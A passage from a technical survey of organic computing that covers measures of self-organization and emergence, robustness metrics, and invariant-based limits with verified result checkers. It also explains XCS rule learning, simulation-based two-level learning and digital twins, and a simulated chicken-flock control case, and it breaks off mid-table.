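They replaced the networks with a statistical description of the message traffic. An observer records the sender, recipient, size and time of every message during a fixed period and estimates the distribution of these features. It then compares this distribution with that of a reference period of the same length, averaging the divergence in both directions. This assumes that agents in a settled system communicate in much the same way from one period to the next and change their pattern when they reorganize.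 The observer does not need to know what the messages mean. It leaves out messages to and from outside units, including any central controller, so a fully centralized system should score close to 0.

The reference can be the period just before the current one or a fixed period at the beginning. A fixed reference makes slow changes easier to detect but may obscure swings back and forth, so Tomforde and colleagues suggested using both. The periods must be long enough to give a reliable distribution and short enough for the system to stay roughly constant within each. Tomforde's group proposed starting with periods of a few observer and controller cycles.

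They explained the expected behaviour with the example of traffic lights that form green waves, but did not simulate it. While a green wave is working well, the junction controllers only send each other "hello" messages to confirm that they are still available. When the main flow of commuters changes from inbound to outbound around midday, the controllers look for new partners, agree on a common cycle length and work out new starting times. The message pattern changes, and the measure rises until the new green waves are in place.

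A settled system therefore scores 0, however well it has organized itself. The entropy measure, by contrast, stays high for as long as a group keeps a stable pattern. The two measures can complement each other, since the entropy measure indicates how much order there is and the other indicates whether the agents are changing it.

Not every change in message traffic is self-organization. A faulty sensor that floods the network with data would also raise the score. Conversely, agents that reorganize through regular broadcasts to everyone would produce almost the same distribution each time, and Tomforde and colleagues concede that their method would give no meaningful result in this case. They also note that the divergence has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if two agents exchange messages for the first time, unless the observer gives unseen events a small probability in advance. The method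 also does not show who caused a reorganization. If a user changes the goals and the agents respond by finding new partners, the score rises just as it would if they had acted on their own, so judging a system's autonomy requires further measures.

Goller later computed a divergence of this kind for a simulated road network, and tested other measures on flocks, cameras and ships. A single measure seldom detected unusual events precisely enough in every situation, so Goller combined several. That seems sensible, since each measure misses different things.

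### Recent general measures

Researchers outside organic computing have developed measures that account for how a system changes over time. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, describes two main approaches. One is Hoel's theory of causal emergence, which applies to systems modelled as Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Researchers merge detailed states into broader ones and check whether the broader states determine what happens next more reliably than the detailed ones do. Klein and colleagues used this approach on protein networks from more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. But finding a good way to merge the states of a large system takes a lot of computation.

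Rosas and colleagues avoided this step with partial information decomposition, which splits the information that several sources give about a target into three kinds. Unique information comes from only one source. Redundant information is available from any of them, like the temperature from two thermometers in the same room. Synergistic information is available only from the sources together. For example, if a lamp is on when exactly one of two randomly set switches is on, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both lets you predict it with certainty. Synergy is a precise version of the old idea that a whole is more than the sum of its parts, and an attribute-by-attribute fingerprint cannot detect it.

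A full decomposition becomes unmanageable with many parts, so researchers use a simpler test. They choose a feature V of the whole system, such as the centre of a flock, and calculate

Ψ = I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ I(X<sub>j,t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>)

This is the information V gives about its own next value, minus the information each part X<sub>j</sub> gives about it separately. A positive result means the whole predicts its own future better than the separate parts do, and counts as emergence.

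The formula can subtract too much when the group is large. Suppose the flock's centre gives 1 bit of information about its next position, and each of ten birds, taken separately, gives the same 0.2 bits. This redundant information should count only once, but the formula subtracts it ten times, for a total of 2 bits. The result is −1, which hides any emergence. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this double counting step by step. Users can make the measures more sensitive by using more computation. The improved measures detected emergence in simulated and real flocking data, which is encouraging for organic computing because its systems often consist of many similar parts that share information. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes how other researchers have begun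 to apply such tests to groups of language-model agents.

*Quantifying Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Models using Mean Information Gain* (2025) addresses a different problem, how to tell types of behaviour apart. Stephen Wolfram sorted simple computational systems into four classes: those that settle into a uniform state, repeat themselves, look random, or form complex, long-lasting structures. Researchers mostly assign systems to these classes by eye, which becomes unreliable near the boundaries. The paper's measure, mean information gain, distinguished all four classes in a simulation of randomly moving agents. An observer could use such a measure to tell a frozen system from one doing something complicated, though the evidence so far comes from a simple model.

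These newer methods account for relationships between parts, which the entropy measure misses. The designer still influences the result, because someone has to choose V, and the methods do not prove that the order came from within, since a shared outside signal can also make the parts move together. They also need observations over many time steps, and a controller may not be able to wait that long. The simple entropy scores are probably better for an observer that has to deliver a value in every cycle, and engineers can run the slower tests on its log file.

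## Setting the limits within which a system may organize itself

Designers must decide how much crowding is acceptable in a group of robots before they can judge whether an entropy score of 0.6 is good or bad. They have to set this limit without prescribing what each robot does. Organic computing researchers have used two methods. One sets thresholds for how well the system performs, and the other lists conditions that every valid arrangement of its parts must meet.

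### Target, acceptance and survival spaces

In the 2008 talk, Schmeck treated a system's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute. For a road junction, the attributes include the number of arriving cars, their speeds and the signal settings. The user supplies criteria, such as the average delay and the number of stops, which divide the space into regions:

- The target space contains the states that fully meet the criteria.
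- The acceptance space adds states that are good enough, according to a threshold the user sets.
- The survival space adds states that are not good enough, but from which control actions can bring the system back into the acceptance space.
- The dead zone contains everything else, meaning states with defects that no control action can repair.

A disturbance, such as a lane closure, moves the system from one state to another. Users can also move the boundaries of the acceptance space. If a city lowers the acceptable average delay from 60 seconds to 40, a junction with a delay of 50 seconds falls outside it, even though its traffic has not changed.

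The size of the survival space depends on the controller as well as the damage. A spare drill enlarges the space only if the controller can use the drill.

### Measuring a recovery

Suppose a factory cell has a target of 60 workpieces an hour, and its owner accepts as few as 45. At 10:00 a drill breaks and output falls to 20 an hour, so the cell leaves the acceptance space but stays within the survival space. The controller redistributes the work, and at 10:15 output rises to 48, which returns the cell to the acceptance space. At noon a technician replaces the drill and output returns to 60.

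Kantert, Tomforde and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Robustness*, measured robustness by the area between the actual performance U and a baseline, which captures both the depth of the drop and the length of the recovery:

D = ∫ (U<sub>baseline</sub> − U) dt

The cell makes 89 workpieces between 10:00 and noon instead of 120, so D is 31. Dividing actual by baseline output gives a robustness of 74%. If the controller did nothing, the cell would make 40 workpieces and its robustness would be 33%.

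The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Kantert and colleagues also allow the acceptable level as a baseline, which here is 90 workpieces over the two hours. The same recovery then scores 99%, because the small surplus after 10:15 almost makes up for the shortfall in the quarter of an hour before it. A fair comparison of two controllers also requires disturbances of the same strength, and they admit that this strength is often hard to quantify.

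One test of the measure used a network of battery-powered radio sensors that relay one another's data. During an attack by malicious nodes, standard routing delivered about 30% of the packets and did not recover until the attack stopped. When the nodes rated their neighbours and avoided the bad ones, delivery returned to nearly 100% while the attack continued. The lost area was 112 for standard routing and 13.7 for routing with ratings.

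Researchers define "robust" differently, so calling a system robust means little without giving the definition. In his talk, Schmeck reserved the word for systems that stay in the acceptance space when disturbed, so the factory cell would be adaptive but not robust. According to Kantert and colleagues, a system is weakly robust in a 2010 version of the scheme if it returns from the survival space within a set time. In their own scheme, the cell is strongly robust because it recovers to an acceptable level during the disturbance and to its target afterwards.

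### Constraints instead of instructions

A threshold on output can show that something is wrong, but not which arrangement of the robots would fix it. Wolfgang Reif's group at the University of Augsburg developed the restore-invariant approach for this purpose. *A specification and construction paradigm for organic computing systems* (Güdemann, Nafz and colleagues, 2008) describes how the designer writes a logical formula, the invariant, that is true exactly when the system can do its job. Writing this formula is much easier than listing every good state.

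The states that satisfy the invariant form what the group calls a corridor of correct behaviour. Inside the corridor the system may organize itself freely, though whether the result still counts as emergence is a separate question. If a failure makes the invariant false, the controller searches for a new configuration that makes it true again.

The group worked mainly on systems in which agents pass items along and process them, as in a factory. Each agent has certain capabilities, and a task is a sequence of capabilities to apply to each item. An agent's role specifies where it gets an item, what it does to the item and where it sends it next. The controller can change the roles, but not the agents' capabilities or the physical connections between them. The invariant combines conditions such as these:

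- An agent's roles use only capabilities that the agent currently has.
- If agent A has a role that passes items to agent B, then B has a role that accepts them from A.
- The steps already applied to an item are always the opening steps of the task, so no agent skips a step or takes one out of order.
- At least one agent completes the task.

In logical notation, the condition on capabilities is

∀a ∈ Agents, ∀r ∈ roles(a): needed(r) ⊆ available(a)

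None of these conditions specifies which robot should drill. Any allocation of roles that meets them all is allowed, including ones the designer never thought of.

This corridor differs from the acceptance space because the invariant covers whether the cell can make the product correctly, not how fast. A cell in which one robot did all the work and changed tools after every step would satisfy the invariant, but its output might be far below what the owner accepts. Designers who care about speed also need a performance threshold.

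### The adaptive production cell

Güdemann and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a simulated production cell with three robots and two self-driving carts. The robots drill a hole in each workpiece, insert a screw and tighten it. Every robot has all three tools and could do the whole job alone, but changing tools takes much longer than using them, so each robot normally does one step.

| | Robot A's working tools | A's role | B's role | C's role |
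|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | drill, insert, tighten | insert | drill | tighten |
| A's drill breaks | insert, tighten | insert | drill | tighten |
| A's inserting tool breaks | tighten | tighten | drill | insert |

Nothing happens when A's drill breaks, because A's role does not use it and the invariant still holds. When A's inserting tool breaks, A's role needs a capability that A no longer has. The observer detects the violation, and the controller passes the problem to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver takes the remaining tools and the connections as fixed and treats the roles as unknowns. One solution is for A and C to swap jobs and the carts to change routes to match.

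The same mechanism handles new goals. If the task changes to drilling three holes, the old roles no longer satisfy the invariant, and the solver searches for roles that do.

The solver took a couple of seconds for a slightly larger cell with three robots, five carts and two storage units. But the number of possible allocations can grow exponentially with the number of agents and capabilities, so Güdemann and colleagues considered a central solver practical only for systems with few components.

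The cell doesn't react to the first broken drill, which is efficient but hides a loss. Output is unchanged and the invariant still holds, yet the cell has one fewer spare tool. For this reason, Görlich-Bucher (2019), in *Dealing with Hardware-related Disturbances in Organic Computing Systems*, proposed a separate measure of physical condition called integrity. In its simplest form, each component counts as 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. Applied to the cell's nine tools, this measure would show the loss after the first breakage, while there is still time to call a technician.

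The distribution of spare tools matters as well as their number. Hoffmann, Nafz and colleagues (2010), in *Developing Self-Organizing Robotic Cells using Organic Computing Principles*, gave the example of a robot with three copies of a tool that no other robot has. The cell can survive two broken tools, but it stops if that robot fails. With one copy on each robot, the cell can survive the loss of a whole robot. The Augsburg group used a formal analysis to find the smallest combinations of failures that would stop production, and arranged the spare tools accordingly.

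### Local repair

*Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour* (Nafz, Seebach and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that avoids depending on a central solver. The agent that detects a violation recruits only as many others as it needs, forming a temporary group called a coalition.

Suppose five agents stand in a line. Agents 2, 3 and 4 apply steps N, M and O, and agent 3 loses the ability to do M.

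1. Agent 3 starts a coalition and invites agent 2, its neighbour on one side. Agent 2 shares what it knows about its own capabilities, roles and connections, but it cannot do M.
2. Agent 3 invites agent 4, its neighbour on the other side, which can do M. The coalition now has all the capabilities it needs for the sequence N, M, O.
3. Agent 4 takes over M and agent 3 takes over O. Agent 2 keeps its step but now sends items to agent 4.
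4. Agent 5 joins because its items will now come from agent 3 instead of agent 4. Its link to the rest of the system stays the same.
5. The coalition puts the new roles into effect and disbands. Agent 1 has kept working throughout.

If none of these neighbours could do M, agent 3 would then invite agents connected to the coalition's members. Repairs therefore take longer when the nearest spare capability is far away.

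An agent that breaks down completely cannot start a repair. Its neighbours detect that its regular "alive" messages have stopped, and each starts its own coalition. When two of these coalitions meet, they merge, choose one leader and work out the missing role from information held by the agents on either side. Coalitions dealing with unrelated failures in distant parts of a large system may never meet and can work in parallel.

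### What the group proved

Nafz and colleagues divided the proof into two parts. They first assumed that the repair mechanism meets a certain specification, and proved that the working system then has the properties its designers want. They then had to show that the mechanism really does meet the specification, which in simplified form is

□(¬INV → ◇(INV ∨ Θ))

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "now or at some later time". Whenever the invariant INV is false, it must eventually become true again, unless Θ holds. Θ is a condition under which the system need not restore INV, such as "too few working tools are left".

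The strength of the guarantee depends on Θ. If the designer allows no exceptions, the mechanism must always succeed, which is unrealistic because spare parts run out. If the mechanism may fail whenever its algorithm finds no solution, an algorithm that always gives up immediately also meets the specification. Nafz and colleagues usually chose a condition between these extremes, such as requiring a repair whenever a working state is reachable.

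The search for new roles may use a neural network or a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by variation and selection. These methods are hard to verify and sometimes return wrong answers. *A Genetic Algorithm for Self-Optimization in Safety-Critical Resource-Flow Systems* (Siefert, Nafz and colleagues, 2011) attributes the rarity of self-organizing systems in safety-critical work to such unpredictability.

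The group's solution was to verify a small program, the result checker, instead of the search algorithm. The checker tests every proposed configuration against the invariant before the configuration takes effect. If a proposal fails, the checker blocks it and sends feedback to the search algorithm. This works because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. Designers can then replace the search algorithm without verifying the new one.

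The checker can reject invalid configurations, but it cannot ensure that the search finds a valid one. The guarantee that the controller never installs an invalid configuration is therefore much stronger than the guarantee that the system will recover.

The group did its proofs in KIV, an interactive theorem prover. The proofs cover systems with an unknown number of agents, because the researchers verified individual components and then proved a theorem that extends the results to the whole system. For local repair, they proved that if a coalition restores the invariant among its own members, the invariant holds for the whole system, provided nothing outside the coalition fails in the meantime.

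All of this concerns a mathematical model of the system, and Güdemann and colleagues warned that the model's properties might not carry over to the real system, with its communication protocols. The approach also depends on detecting failures. If a sensor reports that a broken drill is working, both the observer and the checker will accept a role that uses it. The demonstrations of the production cell were simulations, and in 2010 the group still planned to repeat them with the robots in its laboratory.

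### How the limits can fail

The designer may leave out a constraint. In the production cell, some role allocations could make the carts collide as they travel between robots, because the invariant did not cover the floor layout. The checker would accept such an allocation, since it meets every listed condition. Güdemann and colleagues found that hidden links of this kind often exist between physical machines, and that designers can only deal with them case by case. They also said it is generally hard to decide whether a set of invariants correctly separates working states from faulty ones. They had found no counterexamples to their own set but had not yet proved it correct.

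An invariant can also be too strict. If the designer had required every robot to have all its tools, the first broken drill would have triggered a search for a repair that the controller could not provide, even though the cell did not need one.

Sometimes no valid configuration exists. If all three drills break, for example, no allocation of roles will produce a hole. The model of Nafz and colleagues does not treat the dead zone separately and assumes that the system keeps trying to reconfigure and failing. A real factory needs a point at which the controller stops searching and requests help. Görlich-Bucher proposes that the controller use predictions of which parts are about to fail to schedule maintenance before that point.

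Damage can also occur during the repair, because the specification allows the invariant to be false for a while and sets no deadline for restoring it. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that their design, which plans repairs in a high-level software layer, is unsuitable for repairs that must meet strict time limits. Reconfiguration can also make the whole system unstable or cause it to oscillate, as Goller and Tomforde (2021) pointed out in *On the stability of (self-)adaptive behaviour in continuously changing environments*. For example, a tool with a loose connection might seem to fail and recover every few minutes, and the robots could spend more time swapping jobs than working.

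Restoring an invariant is therefore a reasonable response to a lost tool, because the cell can make up the lost production later. It is no use against a collision, because the carts have crashed by the time the observer detects the violation. A constraint on routes would let the checker reject dangerous role allocations in advance, but collision avoidance, like other basic safety rules, should still be built into the carts.

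## Learning new control rules without testing them on the live system

Limits exclude unacceptable configurations but still allow many that work badly, so the controller also depends on its table of rules. Richter thought that a developer would need tremendous effort to write a good rule for every imaginable situation, so the controller has to create rules itself. Many organic computing projects used a learning classifier system for this, a method from the 1970s that learns if-then rules from reward. The usual variant is XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995. It appeals to organic computing researchers because people can potentially read the rules and see what the system has learned.

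### How XCS works

Each rule, or "classifier", links a condition to an action, like the rules in the controller's table. The condition can be a range of values for each measurement. Instead of a single rating, the rule has three:

- The predicted reward is an estimate of the average reward for taking this action in these situations.
- The prediction error is the typical difference between the predicted and the actual reward.
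- The fitness expresses how accurate the rule's predictions are compared with those of overlapping rules.

A rule's fitness depends on how accurately it predicts the reward, not on how large the reward is. A rule that reliably predicts a bad result therefore has high fitness, and it helps the controller avoid the action that leads to that result.

Suppose the controller for a group of crowding robots has four rules, and the reward runs from 0 to 100 depending on how well the robots spread out.

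| Rule | Condition (crowding score) | Action | Predicted reward | Error | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 0.8 | slow down | 50 | 5 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 to 0.7 | slow down | 30 | 20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.3 to 0.9 | keep wider gaps | 42 | 10 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.0 to 0.3 | do nothing | 80 | 5 | 0.70 |

The observer reports a crowding score of 0.6.

1. XCS collects the rules whose conditions fit. These are A, B and C, which form the match set.
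2. For each action in the match set, it averages the predicted rewards, weighted by fitness. Slowing down gets (0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 30)/0.9 = 43.3, and keeping wider gaps gets 42. XCS chooses to slow the robots down. An unweighted average would have given slowing down only 40, so the unreliable rule B would have changed the decision.
3. The controller carries out the action and measures the reward, which is 60. The rules that recommended the action, A and B, form the action set.
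4. XCS updates these two rules and leaves the others alone.

The updates to the error ε and the predicted reward p are

ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(P − p)

where P is the reward and β is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2, rule A's error rises to 5 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 6 and its predicted reward rises to 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 52. Rule B's error rises from 20 to 22 and its predicted reward from 30 to 36.

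To update the fitness, XCS converts each error into an accuracy, which is 1 if the error is below a threshold and lower if it is above. Suppose the threshold is 10, and rule A gets an accuracy of 1 and rule B gets 0.25. Rule A then has 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the total accuracy in the action set, and rule B has 0.2. Each fitness moves a fifth of the way towards its rule's share, so A's rises from 0.60 to 0.64 and B's falls from 0.30 to 0.28.

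A higher learning rate lets XCS adapt faster but makes the ratings fluctuate more when rewards vary by chance. In tasks where the reward comes only after a series of actions, such as finding food in a maze, P also includes a discounted estimate of future reward.

XCS creates new rules in two ways. From time to time, it copies two rules from the action set, preferring fit ones, and recombines and mutates the copies. If no rule matches the situation, it creates one with a condition that matches the situation and a random action, which is called covering. When the table exceeds its maximum size, XCS deletes rules, mostly from situations that many other rules cover. It is also more likely to delete a rule that still has low fitness after many trials.

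Researchers are still extending the method. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) starts from a variant called XCSF, in which each rule calculates its prediction from the current measurements instead of storing a single number. One rule can then cover a wide range of situations in which the reward changes gradually.

### Why random trials are dangerous

Covering is harmless in a simulated maze, where a wrong turn only adds a few steps. On real equipment a bad trial can do much more harm, and Richter warned that it could make a system fail permanently. Prothmann ruled out covering for traffic lights because a junction has thousands of possible signal plans, and most randomly chosen ones would drastically increase delays. Mutation and recombination have the same drawback, since XCS can rate a new action only by using it.

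XCS also needs many trials. New rules start with default ratings that are often very inaccurate. At a learning rate of 0.2, each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the prediction and a steady reward, so closing nine tenths of the original gap takes about ten trials. A rule can be tried again only when the situation recurs, and the number of combinations of situation and action grows quickly with the number of measurements and settings.

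Prothmann considered two other solutions. Engineers could train XCS before the system goes into service and then switch learning off, but this works only if the training includes every situation that will arise in service. They could also let XCS explore at random in a simulation. That does no harm, but finding a good action among thousands would still take a long time.

### Searching in a model first

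Two-level learning replaces random trials with a deliberate search in a model. Sommer and Tomforde (2016), in *Concepts for Resilient Traffic Management based on Organic Computing*, also call it "sandbox-learning" and give safety as the reason for it. It works like this:

1. When no rule matches the current situation, level 1 sends a description of it to level 2, which sets up a simulation.
2. An evolutionary algorithm generates candidate actions and scores each one in the simulation. It keeps the best, recombines and mutates them, and repeats this until it has used up a fixed number of simulations.
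3. The best candidate becomes the action of a new rule. Its condition covers the observed situation and a margin on either side.
4. Level 1 adds the rule to its table and corrects the rating whenever it uses the rule on the live system.

The simulation supplies the new rule's predicted reward, so level 1 does not have to start from an arbitrary default. Prothmann chose pessimistic initial values for error and fitness because the rule had not yet been shown to work in operation.

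The designer must choose the margin in step 3. If it is too narrow, nearly every situation counts as new and level 2 searches constantly, but if it is too wide, level 1 will apply the action in situations where that action is unsuitable.

A traffic simulator generates cars at random, so a poor signal plan can score well in a lucky run. Repeating each simulation reduces this problem but leaves time to test fewer plans. Prothmann cites experiments by Kesur in which the best use of the time was to simulate each plan once, with the same random numbers for all of them. This makes the comparison fairer because every plan is tested under the same random events.

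### What the controller does during the search

A search can take several minutes, and the controller has to act in the meantime. Prothmann's controller copies the rule whose original situation was most similar to the current one and widens the copy's condition to include the current situation. For example, if the rule covers crowding scores from 0.5 to 0.8 and the current score is 0.85, the copy covers 0.5 to 0.85.

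Before using the copied rule, the controller checks whether the rule's action can handle the new situation. In the traffic version, it checks that the green times are long enough for the number of cars arriving from each direction. If they are not, the controller tries the next most similar rule. If no rule passes, it uses a default plan.

Tomforde, Cakar and Hähner (*Dynamic Control of Network Protocols*, 2009) also copy the nearest rule, but they give the copy a new condition centred on the current situation. They point out that the system then uses only tested actions, but level 2 tested those actions for a different situation. The stopgap therefore relies on similar situations needing similar actions. They often do, but this can fail near a capacity limit, where a few more cars turn a short queue into a growing one. Prothmann's check guards against that case.

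### What a test in the model can guarantee

Level 2 filters out actions that fail in the model, but the ones that pass may still fail in reality, for several reasons:

- The model may be inaccurate. Richter noted that every model simplifies, so the best action in the model is not necessarily the best in the real world.
- The simulated scenarios may be too narrow. Level 2 tests an action for the situation that the observer measured, and a robot may break down five minutes later.
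- The objective function may omit something important. If it scores only crowding, the winning action could be to stop every robot where it stands.
- The time may be too short. An evolutionary algorithm does not guarantee the quality of the best candidate it has found when the search ends.

Live ratings can correct some of these errors, but only after the controller has used the action. The ratings also need a measurement independent of the model. Ordinary road detectors do not measure delay directly, so Prothmann's observer can estimate it from traffic counts and green times with a standard formula. Level 2 can use the same formula instead of a simulation to score its candidates. If it does, any error in the formula distorts the prediction and the live rating in the same way, and level 1 cannot detect it.

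Correcting a rule does not correct the model. If the model underestimates the robots' braking distance, level 1 may eventually downgrade the resulting rule, but level 2 will repeat the mistake in the next unfamiliar situation.

The early experiments did little to test what happens when the model differs from reality. In Richter's experiments, the model was identical to the simulated world, and level 2 was still disappointing. Prothmann used the same traffic simulator for level 2 and for the "live" junction, but level 2 received only traffic counts that real detectors could supply, and its simulations used different random numbers. This tests whether the method copes with incomplete data and chance, but not whether it copes with a simulator that misrepresents how people drive.

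Fixed bounds on the actions protect the system no matter how inaccurate the model is. Prothmann built some of them into the way the search represents a signal plan. Suppose a signal cycle lasts 90 seconds, the changes between phases take up 15 of them, and each of the three phases must last at least 10 seconds. That leaves 45 seconds for the search to divide among the phases. A candidate plan with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 produces phases of 19, 23.5 and 32.5 seconds. Every candidate gives each phase at least 10 seconds, but a plan that respects all the bounds can still cause a long queue.

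### Tuning data networks

Organic network control applies two-level learning to communication protocols, the rules by which devices exchange data. A protocol's settings, such as waiting times and the number of retries, usually stay fixed even when the network changes. The controller adjusts these settings without altering the protocol itself.

*Dynamic Control of Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Tomforde, Hurling and Hähner, 2010) tested this on the moving radio devices that compare situations by counting neighbours in rings. Each device had its own two-level controller, which could change six settings of a broadcast protocol. These settings included the longest time a device waits before forwarding a message, the interval between "hello" messages, and how many "hello" messages can go missing before the device assumes a neighbour is out of range.

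When a device had no matching rule, its level 2 simulated a network with neighbours in the observed sectors. The evolutionary algorithm had a population of 15 combinations of settings and created seven new ones each round. The researchers used different simulators for level 2 (NS-2) and the "live" network (MASON) because they thought an exact model of the real conditions would be unrealistic.

The live network had 100 devices moving around an area of one square kilometre. After ten training runs, the researchers compared the controlled devices with devices using the protocol's manually optimized standard settings, averaging three runs of 10,000 simulated seconds each. The score, messages received divided by messages forwarded, was 0.876 with the standard settings and 0.946 with the controlled devices, an improvement of 7.9%. Most of the gain came from receiving more messages, while forwarding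 fell slightly.

The controller also helped devices recover from disturbances. One device lost contact with all the others for about 350 seconds. Because its controller had lengthened the waiting times, the device received more of the old messages when it came back into range, and its score recovered faster than with the standard settings.

On the same device, level 1 at one point tried a rule that performed slightly worse than the standard settings, even though level 2 had screened its rules. Tomforde and colleagues accepted such losses because the controller has to try different rules to learn. Prothmann's controller avoids these experiments by always choosing the action with the best rating, so it may never discover that a lower-rated action works better in reality.

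The 7.9% figure is evidence that rules from one simulator can work in another. It is weaker evidence that they would work in real radio networks, because both simulators may differ from real networks in the same ways.

In an earlier test with the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, the group had improved the amount of data downloaded or the download time by up to 20%. The main practical obstacle was that small devices such as wireless sensors may not have enough computing power to run the search. In the 2009 paper, Tomforde and colleagues proposed that neighbouring devices share their rules and divide up the searches. They also suggested using idle time to prepare rules for situations that have not occurred yet.

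### Recent work with digital twins

Researchers outside organic computing now use a similar method with digital twins, which are simulations that continuously receive data from the system they represent. Most of these researchers train neural networks instead of if-then rules.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TwinLoop*, simulated vehicles that have to process computing tasks on board or send them to roadside servers. Each vehicle learns from its own experience which option is faster. When conditions change, the twin copies the current state of the system and the vehicles' learned policies, continues the training in simulation and sends the improved policies back. It runs about 25 times faster than the live system, so 500 seconds of simulated practice take about 20 seconds. The researchers changed the conditions three times and measured the average time to complete a task:

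| | More vehicles, heavier tasks | Half the servers slowed down | Servers restored, lighter tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live learning only | 18.3 s | 11.9 s | 4.2 s |
| Twin, one scenario | 10.2 s | 10.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Twin, three scenarios | 9.8 s | 11.4 s | 4.9 s |

The twin helped most after the first change, when the vehicles had to learn a lot quickly. After the last change, the tasks were so easy that learning without the twin worked slightly better. Training on three scenarios with small variations did not consistently work better than training on one. But the twin and the "live" system used the same simulation software, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that the twin always received an accurate copy of the current state. Varied training might be more valuable where the twin does not match the real system.

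*CSLE* (2026), a platform for automating computer security, learns each strategy in a fast simulation based on data from a digital twin, then evaluates it in the twin. If the strategy does badly there, the platform collects more data, updates the simulation and learns again. Evaluating it in the twin can catch a strategy that succeeds only because of a flaw in the simulation, although a flaw in the twin could still let a bad strategy through.

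*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports case studies on the cooling system of a real data centre. A digital twin evaluates policies from several learning methods in advance, and experts also check them. The system used up to 4.09% less energy than under conventional control and still met its service requirements. Cooling suits this approach because the controller usually acts at intervals of minutes, which leaves time for simulation. The paper also describes other researchers' methods for filtering out unsafe actions after a policy has chosen them, which provide the same kind of protection as Prothmann's fixed bounds.

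Some new methods correct the model as well as the policy. In *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), a digital twin replays each run of the physical system and uses the differences between the replay and the real run to adjust its uncertain parameters. It then evaluates candidate policies to guide the next physical run. *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (2025) found that control policies based on a continually updated model earned higher rewards than policies based on a fixed one.

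Such updates could stop level 2 from repeating the same mistake, but they depend on data from conditions the system has already experienced. Level 2 starts a search when a situation is unfamiliar, so the model may be least accurate during these searches, when the controller most relies on it.

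## A worked case: breaking up clusters in a simulated flock of chickens

Chickens in crowded cages sometimes chase a wounded bird and peck it to death, and farmers can lose up to half their animals this way. Researchers at Hannover's technical and veterinary universities had reproduced this behaviour in a simulation that gives each bird a few simple rules. The crowding is unwanted emergence, because the birds cluster around a victim although none of their rules refers to a crowd. Richter rebuilt the simulation to test the observer, the controller and both levels of learning.

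### How the clusters form

Forty birds live on a grid of 30 by 30 cells with closed borders. In each time step, or tick, a bird can move to one of the eight neighbouring cells or stay where it is. Only one bird fits in a cell, and four feeding troughs serve as obstacles. A healthy bird has 100 units of energy. The program creates a wounded bird with 70 to 80 units every 60 ticks, once the previous one has died or healed. It replaces every bird that dies, so the flock always has 40 birds.

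A bird is always in one of five states:

- An idle bird wanders at random.
- A follower has noticed a wounded bird, or another follower, within 15 cells and moves towards it. Once it is next to a wounded bird it starts pecking, and each peck costs the victim one unit of energy.
- A wounded bird tries to get away from the birds around it. It regains one unit in every tick without a peck, becomes idle again at 100 and dies at 0.
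- A frightened bird runs from noise at one cell per tick.
- A disturbed bird has just escaped the noise. For five ticks it wanders at random and ignores wounded birds.

The clusters grow large because followers also follow one another, so a bird too far away to notice the victim can still join the chase. Eight birds fit around a victim. If each pecks once per tick, a bird with 75 units dies in about ten ticks. The cluster then breaks up until the next bird is wounded.

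Without any control, 336 birds died in 10,000 ticks, or about one every 30 ticks. The published settings allow only one new victim every 60 ticks, so they must leave something out. This makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret, but it matters less for comparing the controllers, which all ran on the same program.

### Watching the flock and scaring it apart

Richter gave the observer only the birds' positions, their headings and the number of deaths, all of which a camera above the cage could supply. The observer has no access to the birds' energy. In every tick it calculates the centre of the flock and the relative emergence (how far the entropy is below its maximum) of the x-coordinates, the y-coordinates and the headings. In a run without control, the relative emergence of the x-coordinates rose from about 0.25 to 0.6 or more as a cluster formed, stayed high until the victim died, and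 then fell again.

The controller cannot change a chicken's instincts, so it changes the environment by making a noise at the centre of the flock. It sets how many ticks the noise lasts and how intense it is, and the intensity also determines how far the noise reaches. Richter considered bright light, food and extra troughs as alternatives but tested only noise.

A single noise often fails to save the victim. A bird with 75 units needs 25 ticks without a peck to heal completely, but after a five-tick signal the others ignore it for only about five more ticks. If they run in the same direction as the victim, they can attack again as soon as they calm down. The noise also drains the birds' energy and can kill them if it is too loud or lasts too long. Birds in the middle of a cluster, likely including the victim, suffer most because they cannot leave until the birds around them have moved.

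### What the best fixed rule achieved

The simplest controller makes the same noise whenever the indicators exceed preset thresholds:

(e<sub>x</sub> ≥ t<sub>x</sub> and e<sub>y</sub> ≥ t<sub>y</sub>) or e<sub>h</sub> ≥ 0.3

Here e<sub>x</sub>, e<sub>y</sub> and e<sub>h</sub> are the emergence values for the two coordinates and the heading, and t<sub>x</sub> and t<sub>y</sub> are the thresholds. Mnif, Richter and colleagues had already reduced deaths with a fixed signal of this kind in *Measurement and Control of Self-organised Behaviour in Robot Swarms* (2007). For the dissertation, Richter tried 648 combinations of thresholds, duration and intensity, running each 20 times with different random starting conditions. The best combination set both thresholds to 0.2 and used a noise of intensity 50 lasting five ticks. It cut deaths by 73%, from 336 to 91.

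The timing was critical. The next table shows the average number of deaths in 10,000 ticks for different values of t<sub>x</sub>, with t<sub>y</sub> at 0.2 and a duration of five ticks.

| t<sub>x</sub> | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
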